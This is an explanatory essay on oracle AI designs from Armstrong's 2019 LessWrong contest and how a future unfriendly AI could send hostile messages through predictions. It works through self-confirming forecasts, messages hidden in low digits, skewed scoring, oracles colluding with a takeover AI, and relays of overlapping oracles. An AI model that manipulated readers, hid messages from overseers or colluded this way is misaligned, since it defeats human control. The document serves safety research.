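# Messages from a future unfriendly AI received through an oracle, and whether they can be read safely

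## Oracles, and why some are rewarded only when nobody reads their answers

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that affects the world only through its answers to questions. A user called cousin_it proposed a use for a very capable one in an entry to *Contest: $1,000 for good questions to ask to an Oracle AI* (2019), a competition that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong ran on the discussion forum LessWrong. A group of people would resolve to write, in a week's time, the most useful note they could have sent to themselves today, and would ask the oracle to predict what they will write. The note could hold lottery numbers, scientific papers, the locations of disasters, or anything else within the oracle's size limit. The group would be reading a forecast of the note, so nothing would have to travel back in time.

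The same entry warned that if an unfriendly AI (a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human interests) has taken control by the end of the week, a correct prediction of the note will reproduce text that the AI chose.

How serious this threat is depends on how the oracle earns its reward. In the design cousin_it had in mind, the oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and a co-author introduced this rule to deal with an older problem.

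### Why an AI that only answers can still manipulate

It is difficult to give a superintelligent system goals that are safe to pursue. If nobody knows how to do that, one fallback is to build an oracle, a confined system that pursues no goals in the outside world and answers questions through a single output channel. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

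The danger comes from the oracle's answers, which people read and act on. An oracle that understood its readers well enough could try to talk, bribe or blackmail its way out of confinement. Armstrong and O'Rourke modeled this risk in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that at least one possible answer leads to the oracle's release and that release brings the highest possible reward, so any oracle clever enough to find that answer will give it. They conceded that nobody knows how easily humans can be manipulated this way, but they assumed the worst because a design that holds up against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also hold up against a weaker one.

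An oracle can also manipulate people without escaping, just by making ordinary forecasts, because a forecast that people read can change what it forecasts. Armstrong gives an example in *Predicting perverse donors*. The owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year in profit asks a smart AI for next year's figure, and the AI answers zero. The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen some fatal problem and closes the firm, so profit is zero and the forecast is exactly right. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define such a self-confirming prediction as a fixed point, meaning that it equals what the forecaster believes given that the forecaster has made that prediction.

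Even the proper scoring rules that forecasters have long used don't reliably fix this. Under these rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, but that guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modelled the case where announcing a probability shifts the true probability, and showed that proper scoring rules can then reward a forecaster for manipulating the world. Suppose that announcing a 50% chance of some event leaves the chance at 50%, while announcing 99% pushes it up to 99%. Either forecast is honest, since it matches the true chance once announced. But the expected squared error is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast, so the forecaster scores better by announcing 99%, whether or not anybody wanted the event to happen. The post *Underspecification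 of Oracle AI* makes the general point that an oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable.

Self-confirming predictions can also be very far from what would have happened if no prediction had been made. In Armstrong's title example, a donor has already written a cheque for £1,000,000 but, on hearing any forecast of the gift, rewrites the cheque for one pound less than the forecast. The only accurate forecast is then zero, whatever the original cheque was for. If the donor instead adds a pound, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate forecast is £2,000,000. Armstrong admits that real donors do not behave like this, and he expects most published forecasts to change outcomes only slightly. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. His extreme case is a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits,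 read as positions in the alphabet, spell SUPERINT. The owner sees the message and builds a superintelligence, which delivers exactly that profit. Even an AI with no malice could give this forecast if it worked out that the number would come true.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main remedy is to stop the oracle's reward from depending on how its answer affects readers. They add a rare random event, called erasure, in which the system permanently hides the answer from people and a machine scores it. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would also remove that dependence, but it would leave the oracle no reason to answer well.

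Write F for the quantity people ask about, o for the oracle's answer and E for erasure. Let I equal 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it does not. If R is the ordinary reward for accuracy, the counterfactual oracle receives

R′ = I × R.

Whenever people read the answer, I is 0, and so is the reward, whatever the readers go on to do (letting the oracle out included). All the expected reward comes from erasure. With 𝔼 for expected value and P for probability,

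𝔼[R′] = P(E) × 𝔼[R | E].

The oracle has no influence over P(E), so the best answer is the same whether erasure happens half the time or once in a hundred. Now take R to be minus the squared error. Then

𝔼[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (𝔼[F | E] − o)².

When erasure happens, nobody reads o, so o cannot affect F, and the variance and mean on the right-hand side do not depend on o. The oracle therefore does best by setting o = 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody ever reads the answer. A counterfactual oracle thus predicts the erasure world, meaning the course of events that follows a hidden answer, even when people do read its answer.

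One of Armstrong's sample questions for the contest shows how an episode runs. The 1% is an illustrative figure.

1. The operators ask for Google's stock price a month from now. They commit themselves, should erasure happen, not to put the question again during that month, to this oracle or any other.
2. The oracle produces a number, which goes into a sealed store.
3. A random draw follows. With probability 99% there is no erasure: the oracle's episode ends with zero reward, the machine shuts it down, and only then do the operators read the number.
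4. With probability 1% there is an erasure. Nobody reads the number. An automated system waits out the month, looks up the price from a source that the operators fixed in advance, and gives the oracle minus the squared difference.

The month between answer and scoring is the prediction horizon.

In an invented example, the stock will be worth $200 on average if no forecast is published, with a standard deviation of $10, but publishing a forecast of $250 would cause enough buying to take it to exactly $250. An oracle scored on its published forecasts does best by forecasting $250, because its error is then zero. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only in the 1% of cases where nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by causing the buying. In those cases, a forecast of $250 has an expected squared error of 2,600, while a forecast of $200 has one of 100. Weighted by the 1% probability,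 the expected reward is −26 for forecasting $250 and −1 for forecasting $200.

The design fails without the promise not to ask again. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer becomes a forecast of a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. This restores the influence that erasure was supposed to remove. The operators want the value of F with both answers hidden.

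The price of all this is that the answer describes a world the readers do not inhabit. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the gap with a small neural network trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the experiment hid the forecast, each company earned a fixed base amount. When it published the forecast, the company earned 70% of the base plus 60% of the forecast, so a company with a base of 6 and a forecast of 6 ended up with 7.8. The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error on those fell to zero, while its error on published forecasts did not. (A self-confirming forecast for the same company would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.)

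Sometimes people want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks hope for self-negating prophecies, warnings that stop being true because somebody acts on them. In Holtman's version of the design, answers are erased only in the world model the system uses for planning, so the operators never have to throw away a real answer.

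The design's users must also be able to specify F fully and measure it in the erasure world. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody actually tests the treatment after an erasure. But the design does not limit the amount of output. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle answer many questions within one erasure event by adding up the rewards. With an automatic measure of similarity between texts, the answer can be a whole document, such as next week's note.

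The proof assumes that the automated scoring can't be manipulated, a condition Armstrong and O'Rourke state in passing. They had in mind manipulation by the oracle, but the proof also doesn't cover cases where some other agent in the erasure world chooses what F will be.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Their other design lets people read the answer but restricts what it can be. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short fixed list of answers, at the extreme just "yes" and "no", and the designers exclude any answer that might lead to the oracle's release. For more general questions, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, though that estimate is obviously the least reliable part of the method.

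Suppose the oracle must pick, from a list of n companies, the one whose stock will do best over the coming week. The operators read the answer, invest if they like, and rank the companies at the end of the week. The reward is (n − rank) / (n − 1), which is 1 for picking the best performer and 0 for picking the worst. Since the operators read the answer before they score it, it can still be self-confirming. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where knowing the answer does not change which answer is best, and warn against those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

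The list offers protection only if the oracle is episodic, meaning that it maximises the reward for its current answer and gives no weight to later ones. An oracle that also valued later rewards could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination. Armstrong's contest rules required both designs to be episodic, with one run per episode and the reward settled by the time the episode ends.

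### Erasure as the choice of a training example

The counterfactual oracle is fairly ordinary in machine-learning terms, as Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, explained in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). In supervised learning, a system produces an output, a program compares it with a correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the system to shrink the difference. Erasure means that the current episode has become a training episode. The label is the later real-world outcome, which the output must not influence.

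Unusually, the selection happens only after the system has responded. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described the same scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, with a random subset of cases selected for labeling. If the system cannot predict which cases will be selected, it cannot behave one way in training and another way in use.

This translation also exposes a gap in the argument from rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke reason about an oracle that maximises R′, but training selects a model that scored well on past episodes, and that model might be pursuing something else that happened to produce the same scores. Christiano raised this point in the discussion under the contest post. He wanted arguments about which models training will find, and distrusted the inference that a model will avoid manipulation because manipulation isn't rewarded. Wei Dai lists the same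 gap among several unsolved problems and calls the paper's description of its designs as "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading. That criticism seems fair for any oracle somebody might actually train. The formula is still useful because it isolates what would go wrong even if training worked perfectly, and that includes the message from a future AI.

### The contest

Safe oracles are of little use without questions worth asking. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful: $350 for the best question to each type of oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. Entrants had until the end of August, and had to specify how long an episode would last and how the outcome would determine the reward.

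He announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai and a user called William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize. Wei Dai proposed asking an oracle where investigators will find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or in planning. The oracle can answer only with map coordinates and a type of hiding place. William_S's oracle picks one line of criticism from a prepared list of ways to criticize a plan for building aligned AI. People then spend time on that criticism and on a randomly chosen one, and the oracle earns its reward if its pick is more useful.

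The counterfactual prize also went to Wei Dai, for a family of questions that ask the oracle what humans would have achieved had they done some difficult piece of work. In one, the oracle predicts the best posts over some future period on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment. A program scores the prediction by its similarity to the posts that readers vote to the top in the erasure world. Wei Dai thought this might speed up safety research considerably while being safe, because it would only show researchers something like what they would have written themselves.

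A commenter asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate the readers. Wei Dai suggested predicting a more secure forum, such as one internal to a research team. That helps only while the team controls the forum, and the objection applies to the whole winning category, because the more a question relies on future text, the more its safety depends on who writes it. Armstrong gave cousin_it $150, half of the pot for ideas that did not quite work, for finding a flaw of this kind in oracles whose prediction periods overlap.

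## How an unfriendly AI could become the author of a prediction

The flaw that cousin_it found appears even with a single oracle. Suppose the group asks a counterfactual oracle to predict next week's note, and that if the answer were erased, an unfriendly AI would seize control on day five and write the note on day seven. Erasure is rare, so the group will usually read the answer, which is a message from an AI that nobody has built yet.

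cousin_it drew a broad conclusion from this. High-bandwidth oracles, meaning those that can give long answers, are not unfriendly in themselves, but any unfriendly AI that might arise later could exploit them, so people should use them less as the risk of such an AI grows. In a later comment cousin_it went further and said that people shouldn't use them at all. Wei Dai found that too categorical, since under some probabilities an oracle might still be the best option available.

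The most important probability is that of an unfriendly AI taking over in the erasure world before the prediction horizon ends. It can be higher than in the world where people read the answer. As cousin_it pointed out, if a project to build a friendly AI depends on oracles, it lacks their help in the erasure world, so an unfriendly AI is more likely to be built first.

### An honest oracle is enough

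In cousin_it's version, an unfriendly AI could write the note that the oracle predicts, even though the oracle works properly and Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof for their design holds.

A hostile message can get through only if the AI takes over before the note is due, controls the text that the scoring machine will read, and chooses to aim that text at the oracle's readers. The oracle must also predict the text well enough to reproduce it. This could be difficult, because an AI able to seize the world may be far more capable than the oracle, but an AI that wants its message to get through has a strong reason to be predictable. It can choose the plainest text that would achieve its aim, so that a weaker reasoner can work out what the text will be.

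No change to the oracle's motives closes this route, and a more accurate oracle only gives its readers a better copy.

### An oracle with something to gain

Armstrong analysed a version in which the oracle has a reason to help the unfriendly AI. The oracle forecasts the value of a variable two days ahead. After one day, an unfriendly AI takes over everything, including the variable and perhaps the oracle's own hardware. The AI can then read the stored forecast and reward the oracle, either by setting the variable to whatever value suits the forecast or by breaking open the box and entering the maximum score. It gives this reward if the forecast contains a message that leads people to switch on an unfriendly AI sooner. The oracle and the AI never need to communicate, because the oracle can work out what such an AI would reward and answer accordingly, perhaps hiding the message in the less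 significant digits of its number.

Here the proof fails, because an AI reads the hidden answer and changes F, the quantity people ask about, to suit.

Including the AI's message may barely increase the oracle's expected error. In the earlier stock example, the honest forecast of $200 had an expected squared error of 100. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI takes over, and that it will then set the recorded price equal to the forecast if the digits after the cents spell out its message, and otherwise leave the price alone. Adding those digits moves the forecast by less than a cent, which adds less than 0.0001 to the expected squared error. The 1% chance that the AI makes the price match the forecast lowers the expected squared error from 100 to about 99. With the other figures unchanged, including the message reduces the oracle's expected error whenever the chance of takeover exceeds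 roughly one in a million.

An oracle would do this only if it reasoned about what an AI in the erasure world would do with the stored answer, and valued the reward however it came about. A model produced by ordinary training might do neither, since no AI rewarded hidden messages in any of its training episodes. Designers could also try to put the stored answer, the data source and the reward out of reach, though it is hard to see what protection would hold against an AI that had already taken over everything else. None of these defences works against cousin_it's version, in which the oracle is honest, so that version is harder to prevent.

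A comment in the contest discussion pointed out that low-bandwidth oracles have a milder form of the problem. Suppose an unfriendly AI is about to arise and the operators ask which of several actions to take. If one action would stop the AI, the oracle has a reason to recommend another, under which the AI wins and gives the oracle the highest score. People read and follow that answer, so the whole exchange takes place in a single world.

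### Sampled notes and the most probable note

How often the group reads a hostile note depends on how it extracts an answer from the oracle's forecast. A good forecaster usually can't predict the note's exact text, so it assigns a probability to each possible text. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an unfriendly AI takes over in the erasure world within the week, and that if it does, it always uses the note for its own purposes.

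If the oracle draws one note at random according to its probabilities, the group gets a hostile note 1% of the time. If it draws fifty independently, the chance that at least one is hostile is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

With sixty-nine samples, the chance that an unfriendly AI wrote at least one of them passes one half. Drawing many notes and keeping the most impressive one is worse, because a very capable AI trying to impress probably wrote it.

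Requesting only the single most probable note is less safe, even though people write 99% of the notes. This follows directly from a scoring rule that Armstrong and O'Rourke give for questions of this type, though they don't apply it to hostile text.

The oracle names a value x, here a complete text, and a probability o that the outcome will be exactly x. Let h equal 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. One reward that fits their recipe is

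2oh − o²,

paid only on erasure. If the true probability of x is p, the expected reward is 2op − o². This is highest at o = p, where it equals p². So the oracle reports its probability honestly, and it does best by naming whichever text has the largest p.

Changing one word of a note makes it a different text, so the probability of a human note is divided among a huge number of possible texts. If there are, conservatively, a trillion equally likely human notes, each has a probability of about 10⁻¹². The AI can settle on one exact string, which gets the whole 1% takeover chance, or 10⁻². Naming that string earns an expected 10⁻⁴ on erasure, while naming any human note earns about 10⁻²⁴, so the oracle names the hostile string every time. A takeover chance of one in a billion would give the same result, because the AI's string would still be a thousand times more probable than any human note.

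This depends on the oracle being able to tell which string the AI would choose. If many different AIs might take over, or if the text would depend on events later in the week, the 1% is divided among the possible texts. Even if it is split equally over a million texts, each still has a probability of 10⁻⁸, far above 10⁻¹². A very predictable human note would defeat the AI. For example, if there is a 2% chance that the group forgets and writes nothing, the most probable note is a blank page. The reported probability is also a clue to who wrote the note, since a particular five-hundred-word text would hardly ever have a 1% chance of being written by people.

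Other scoring rules change the result. A reward for an exact match picks out the most probable text, just as before. A reward for similarity is kinder. Suppose identical texts score 1 and two typical human notes score 0.30. Naming a typical human note then earns about 0.30 on average. A hostile string that resembles human notes less closely, at 0.10, earns

0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109,

and the oracle won't choose it. But a hostile string that passes for a typical human note earns 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307 and wins narrowly. The AI therefore has to write something close to what the group would have written, and how much this restricts it depends on how good the measure of similarity is.

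Forecasts of a number under squared error are surprisingly vulnerable to manipulation. The oracle's best answer is the average over all erasure worlds, including those with a takeover. With the $200 stock and a 1% chance of takeover, an AI that wants the published forecast to be $250 can record a price of $5,200, because 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 5,200 = 250. The AI controls only one erasure world in a hundred, but if it knows the rest of the oracle's forecast precisely, readers see its chosen number every time. Limits on F help a lot. If the scoring machine accepts only prices from $0 to $1,000, the AI can move the forecast only between $198 and $208, though that still leaves room for a message in the small digits.

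### Why the AI would bother

All this assumes that the AI chooses to use the note, and it isn't obvious why it should. In the erasure world, it has already won and nobody will ever read the oracle's answer. The AI's text can only have an effect in a course of events where no erasure happened, which isn't real from the AI's perspective. Using the note also takes resources, since the AI must compose the text, keep the scoring machinery running until the horizon ends and, in Armstrong's version, arrange the oracle's reward.

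Wei Dai noticed that the threat to a counterfactual oracle depends on how the unfriendly AI handles a decision theory puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega explains all this to you for the first time after the toss, and tells you that the coin came up tails.

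Handing over the $100 gains you nothing, since the coin has landed and you will never see the $10,000. Before the toss, though, the two policies compare like this:

- paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950;
- refusing is worth $0.

You would gladly have committed to paying if anyone had given you the chance. The puzzle is whether you should pay even though you never made that commitment.

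Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is imperfect. If its prediction is right with probability a, whatever your policy, paying is better when 5,000a − 50 exceeds 5,000(1 − a), that is, when a is above 50.5%. Similarly, an oracle that only sometimes reproduces the AI's text could be good enough.

In the oracle's case, erasure plays the part of tails. The AI finds itself in the erasure world and can pay a cost C there. The gain G falls in the world where people read the answer. With ε for the probability of erasure, an AI that judges the policy from before the draw will write the message if

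ε × C < (1 − ε) × G.

At an erasure probability of 1%, this means the AI should accept any loss up to 99 times the gain. At 50%, the loss has to be smaller than the gain. The counterfactual oracle gives the same answer whether erasure is common or rare, but the AI's motive gets stronger the rarer erasure is. Operators could weaken that motive by erasing 99% of answers, which would cut the acceptable loss to about 1% of the gain. But they would also give up almost everything they built the oracle for, and an AI that runs a planet could still find a note worth writing because it would take so little of its resources.

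In the formula, G is the gain from a message that people actually receive. If the oracle samples one note, a 1% chance of takeover cancels out, because the AI makes its sacrifice only if it takes over and its text comes out equally rarely. If the oracle always names the most probable note, the AI still makes the sacrifice in only 1% of erasure worlds, but its message comes out in every answer that people read, so the sacrifice it would accept rises a hundredfold.

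G may be smaller than it looks. The AI that wrote the message gains only if the readers act on it and end up with an AI that shares its goals. An AI that expected to take over the readers' world anyway gains only some extra time there.

Hostile text could also reach the readers even if the AI that wrote it had no interest in their world. An AI still hiding in the erasure world might write the note to deceive the people around it, for ordinary causal reasons. The oracle would forecast that text as accurately as any other.

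### Would an advanced AI pay?

LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes how theories of rational choice disagree about Omega's offer. An agent using causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best causal consequences, refuses to pay. So does an agent using evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. An agent using updateless decision theory pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin landed.

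The main reason to expect capable AIs to be updateless is that being updateless is useful. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. A causal agent would pay once the virus was out, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. An agent that picks the best overall policy would refuse to pay, so the researcher doesn't release it. The paper adds that an agent choosing policies can always imitate one that reacts to its observations, but not vice versa.

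Counterfactual mugging can also take a much more ordinary form than the version with Omega. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob works out that a hidden card must be high, so she loses $1 on each high card, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, Bob stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. To keep the secret, she has to accept a loss when her card is low so that she loses less when it is high. Any AI that negotiates or competes would benefit from being able to keep secrets this way.

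cousin_it has also proposed a version with Omega asking for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then paying $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. Agents who pay end up with $9,900 for certain, and agents who ignore the other side get nothing.

A defender of causal decision theory can accept all these sums and still refuse. The blog post *Poor one-boxers* argues this using Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller amount on the table. People who take only the closed box ("one-boxers") usually end up richer, but the post replies that they were offered better choices. They could take $100 or $110, while everyone else could take $0 or $10. The set-up rewards the disposition to one-box, but that doesn't make one-boxing rational. This is a fair point about rationality, but it matters less here because the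 danger depends on what AIs will do, whether or not it is rational.

A more practical objection is that AIs might not acquire the disposition even if it would benefit them. A causal agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to become more like an updateless one, but Soares and Fallenstein show that the repair is incomplete. The agent will fix its behaviour for predictions made after the rewrite, since its new design can cause those, but it sees no benefit in doing so for predictions based on an earlier state of its code. The oracle makes its forecast before the unfriendly AI exists, so an AI that started out causal and repaired itself would still not write the note. It would also need to choose as if its decision fixed the output of every accurate model of its own reasoning, including the one in the oracle. Soares and Fallenstein treat this as the second ingredient of updateless decision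 theory.

Another limit, which Demski and Garrabrant point out, is that updateless reasoning makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee all the possible situations. A realistic agent keeps having to think of new ones. An AI whose starting beliefs included nothing about oracles and erasure would have no policy for dealing with them.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto develops this into a broader case against expecting strong updatelessness. An agent that lets its actions depend on new information can respond better to events, but others can exploit that dependence. If it rules out that dependence, it is betting heavily on its early beliefs. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximise their expected winnings and so go broke more often than cautious ones, though he allows that exploitation might also ruin agents that do update. He thinks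 it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will converge on one neatly specified, high level of updatelessness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of this line of decision theory, objected that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it reacts to each new fact the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed with that description but said the trade-off remains, since the agent still has to decide in advance which facts its actions may depend on.

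Soto's worry is strongest where several powerful agents try to out-commit one another, or where the unknown fact is mathematical. The erasure draw is a much simpler case, because it is a physical random event with a known probability. A commenter on Soto's post suggested that agents should be updateless about such observations while still updating on the results of their own calculations. An AI built that way would pass the first of the two tests for writing the note. To pass the second, it would have to see the oracle's forecast as depending on its choice.

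A commenter under Nesov's post raised a different objection by imagining a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. With the amounts in Nesov's post, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about 33%. For an unfriendly AI, No-mega might be a developer who tests models for willingness to send such messages and deletes the willing ones. But the AI in the erasure world has usually got past its developers, and it has good evidence that the oracle exists.

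Evidence from current language models is limited and mixed. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* studies reinforcement learning in a game where a model plays against a copy of itself. Two copies do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose each copy scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 3 and its partner 0. If half the copies cooperate, cooperators average 1 and defectors average 2. Training that reinforces above-average results then favours defection, and with it the causal reasoning that led to defecting. The post reports this effect in Kimi K2.6 and calls for measurements in more realistic settings.

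Other results show models leaning away from causal decision theory. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, tested 15 frontier models on 64 problems and found an average of 84% support for the evidential answer. This doesn't show that the models would pay Omega, since evidential decision theory also refuses. Researchers can now track such attitudes more systematically with DTBench, a test by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that has 407 questions on reasoning about Newcomb-like problems and another 130 on models' attitudes to them. Epoch AI publishes results from the test. All of this is weak evidence about an AI capable of a takeover, which might reason quite differently from the models it descends from.

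The fact that a disposition makes an agent harder to exploit also does not show that advanced AIs will behave that way. Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a parallel argument fails, namely that sophisticated systems will avoid exploitation and will therefore maximise expected utility.

It is therefore plausible, but far from proven, that an unfriendly AI would write the note. How much this doubt reduces the risk depends on whether the group samples a note or takes the most probable one. If only one in ten of the AIs that might take over would write the note, the chance that a sampled note is hostile falls from 1% to 0.1%. The most probable note would still be hostile, because the AIs that do write notes can still put a probability of 10⁻³ on their chosen string, compared with 10⁻¹² for any human note.

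### An AI that may exist only inside the forecast

Even an AI that reasons purely causally might have a motive to write. To forecast what the AI will say, the oracle may need a model of it, perhaps one detailed enough to reproduce its reasoning. It would seem to the modelled AI that it was in the erasure world with a note to fill in. It might have no way to tell that it is part of the oracle's calculation, and a real AI in the erasure world might be equally unable to rule this out.

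The two positions have very different consequences. The real AI's text reaches nobody who can help it. The modelled AI's text goes into the oracle's answer, which people will read unless erasure happens. If the AI gives probability r to being the model, and only the real AI bears the cost, then writing is worthwhile in the ordinary causal sense when

r × (1 − ε) × G > (1 − r) × C.

If r is one half and the chance of erasure is 1%, the AI will accept a loss of up to 99% of the gain. If r is 1%, it will still accept a loss of up to 1% of the gain, which may be more than enough to produce a short text.

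While discussing oracles that cooperate with each other, Armstrong made the general point that if an agent doesn't know which of several copies it is, even causal decision theory can lead it to choose the policy that would be best for all of them to follow. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that selects policies as behaving as if it couldn't tell whether it is seeing the real event or is itself someone's prediction.

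It is unclear how large r should be. An oracle might predict the text from general patterns without running anything that resembles the AI, just as people can predict a chess program's opening move without simulating the program. If the oracle does run a model of the AI, there is no settled rule for dividing probability between the model and the original. The AI must also care about the world outside the oracle, because one that values only its immediate surroundings would have no reason to prefer a message that people read.

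Armstrong's remedy for oracles is to specify in advance which copy the agent should assume it is, and to have it act on that assumption even if it is false. This works only if someone controls the agent's design, and the people reading an oracle's answer don't control the design of an AI that might later take over the erasure world.

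## Relaying the message to earlier dates, and ways to break the relay

A single oracle can carry a hostile note back only as far as its prediction horizon, but a series of oracles with overlapping horizons can carry the AI's influence much further. Even if each oracle looks only a week ahead, an AI that takes over next year could affect someone reading an oracle's output today.

People might build such a relay on purpose. In cousin_it's scheme, the group reads a forecast of next week's note. If that note includes what the group will have read by then about the following week, today's readers get news from two weeks ahead, and fifty-two weekly notes would bring news from a year ahead. If each step has a 1% chance of erasure, all 51 intermediate answers survive with probability 0.99⁵¹, or about 60%. cousin_it mentioned the idea in *Contest* only to advise against it, because an unfriendly AI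 at the far end could take over the notes and make its own creation much more likely.

A relay can also form without anyone planning it. An oracle shuts down immediately unless there is an erasure, and Armstrong and O'Rourke allow operators to start another as soon as the previous one has shut down. Anyone who asks a question with a month-long horizon every day therefore has about thirty horizons overlapping at any time.

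### A chain of two-day forecasts

Armstrong worked out how the relay operates when the oracles can gain from it. In this illustration of his argument, an oracle answers a question at 9 a.m. every day in June. Each answer has its own 1% chance of being erased, and a machine scores erased answers 48 hours later. If all the oracles were honest, an unfriendly AI would take over at noon on 30 June.

1. The horizon of the 29 June oracle runs to 9 a.m. on 1 July, so it includes the takeover. The AI will reward this oracle if its stored answer contains a message that would lead readers to switch on an unfriendly AI sooner. The oracle therefore includes one.
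2. People almost certainly read that answer, and by the evening of 29 June they have switched on an unfriendly AI.
3. The horizon of the 28 June oracle ends at 9 a.m. on 30 June, three hours before the original takeover. But there is now an AI on the evening of 29 June that can offer the same reward. The 28 June answer therefore contains a message too, and its readers switch on an AI that evening.
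4. The same reasoning applies to the oracle of 27 June, and so on back to 1 June.

Erasure doesn't prevent this because it hides only one answer. Let E₁ be the erasure of the 28 June answer and E₂ the erasure of the 29 June answer. Since the draws are independent, the 28 June oracle does best by forecasting

𝔼[F | E₁] = 0.01 × 𝔼[F | E₁, E₂] + 0.99 × 𝔼[F | E₁, not E₂].

So 99% of the weight falls on a world where people read the next day's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed that 𝔼[F | E₁] can differ from 𝔼[F | E₁, E₂], but they treated this only as a danger of asking a second oracle the same question. In the relay, the next oracle may belong to strangers and answer an unrelated question, so promising not to repeat the question doesn't help.

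With honest oracles the steps are the same, except that each AI writes the text that the previous day's oracle is forecasting.

Whether the AI's influence fades as the message passes to earlier dates depends on how people extract their answers. Suppose the original takeover has a 1% chance, the AI always writes a hostile note, and every hostile note that people read succeeds. If each group samples one note, the chance of a hostile one is multiplied by 0.99 at each link, so on 1 June it is still about 0.75%. If only half the hostile notes succeed, the chance falls below one in 100,000 after ten links.

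Asking for the single most probable note makes the relay much stronger. The 29 June oracle then returns the hostile text even if a takeover has only a 1% chance, because no particular human note is nearly as probable. In the erasure world of the 28 June oracle, people usually read that text. If such texts always succeed, the chance of an AI on 29 June rises from almost nothing to 99%.

### What each link needs

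The horizons can differ in length, but they must overlap for long enough. Armstrong points out that a message is useless to the relay if it only helps prepare for an AI at some later date, because an oracle gives no weight to anything that happens after its answer is scored. In the June example, the readers have 24 hours to get from the message to a working AI that can reward the previous day's oracle, which is plausible only if they had nearly built one already. With year-long forecasts started a month apart, they would have eleven months.

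A relay requires less if people run it deliberately. The hostile text could persuade its readers to copy it into their next note. It could then travel back through many notes, without an AI arising on the way, until it reaches people who can build one.

Each AI in Armstrong's chain must also be willing to accept a loss for the sake of a branch of events it isn't in, as in counterfactual mugging, while the oracles need only ordinary causal reasoning. A friendly AI could use the same chain, which would worry Armstrong much less.

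Armstrong claimed that the chain can hasten an unfriendly AI but cannot create one, because nothing would start the chain if no such AI would ever have arisen with honest oracles. A commenter later doubted this, asking whether two oracles running at the same time could cooperate to bring about an AI that rewards them both. Armstrong then added a warning to his post that oracles able to trade with each other could produce an AI directly. Even without such trades, the relay can do more than hasten an AI. When people ask for the most probable note, it can turn a 1% chance of an AI into a near certainty.

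### Scoring only when all the answers are erased

One of Armstrong's remedies is to reward an oracle only if erasure hides its own answer and the answer of every other oracle that publishes within its horizon. The oracle would then forecast a world where nobody reads any of those answers, so no later answer could pass a message on.

With independent draws, this almost never happens. If a three-day horizon contains three daily answers, the probability that all three are erased is one in a million. For thirty daily answers, it is 10⁻⁶⁰. A perfect reward maximiser would give the same answers anyway, but a system that learns from scored episodes would have almost none to learn from.

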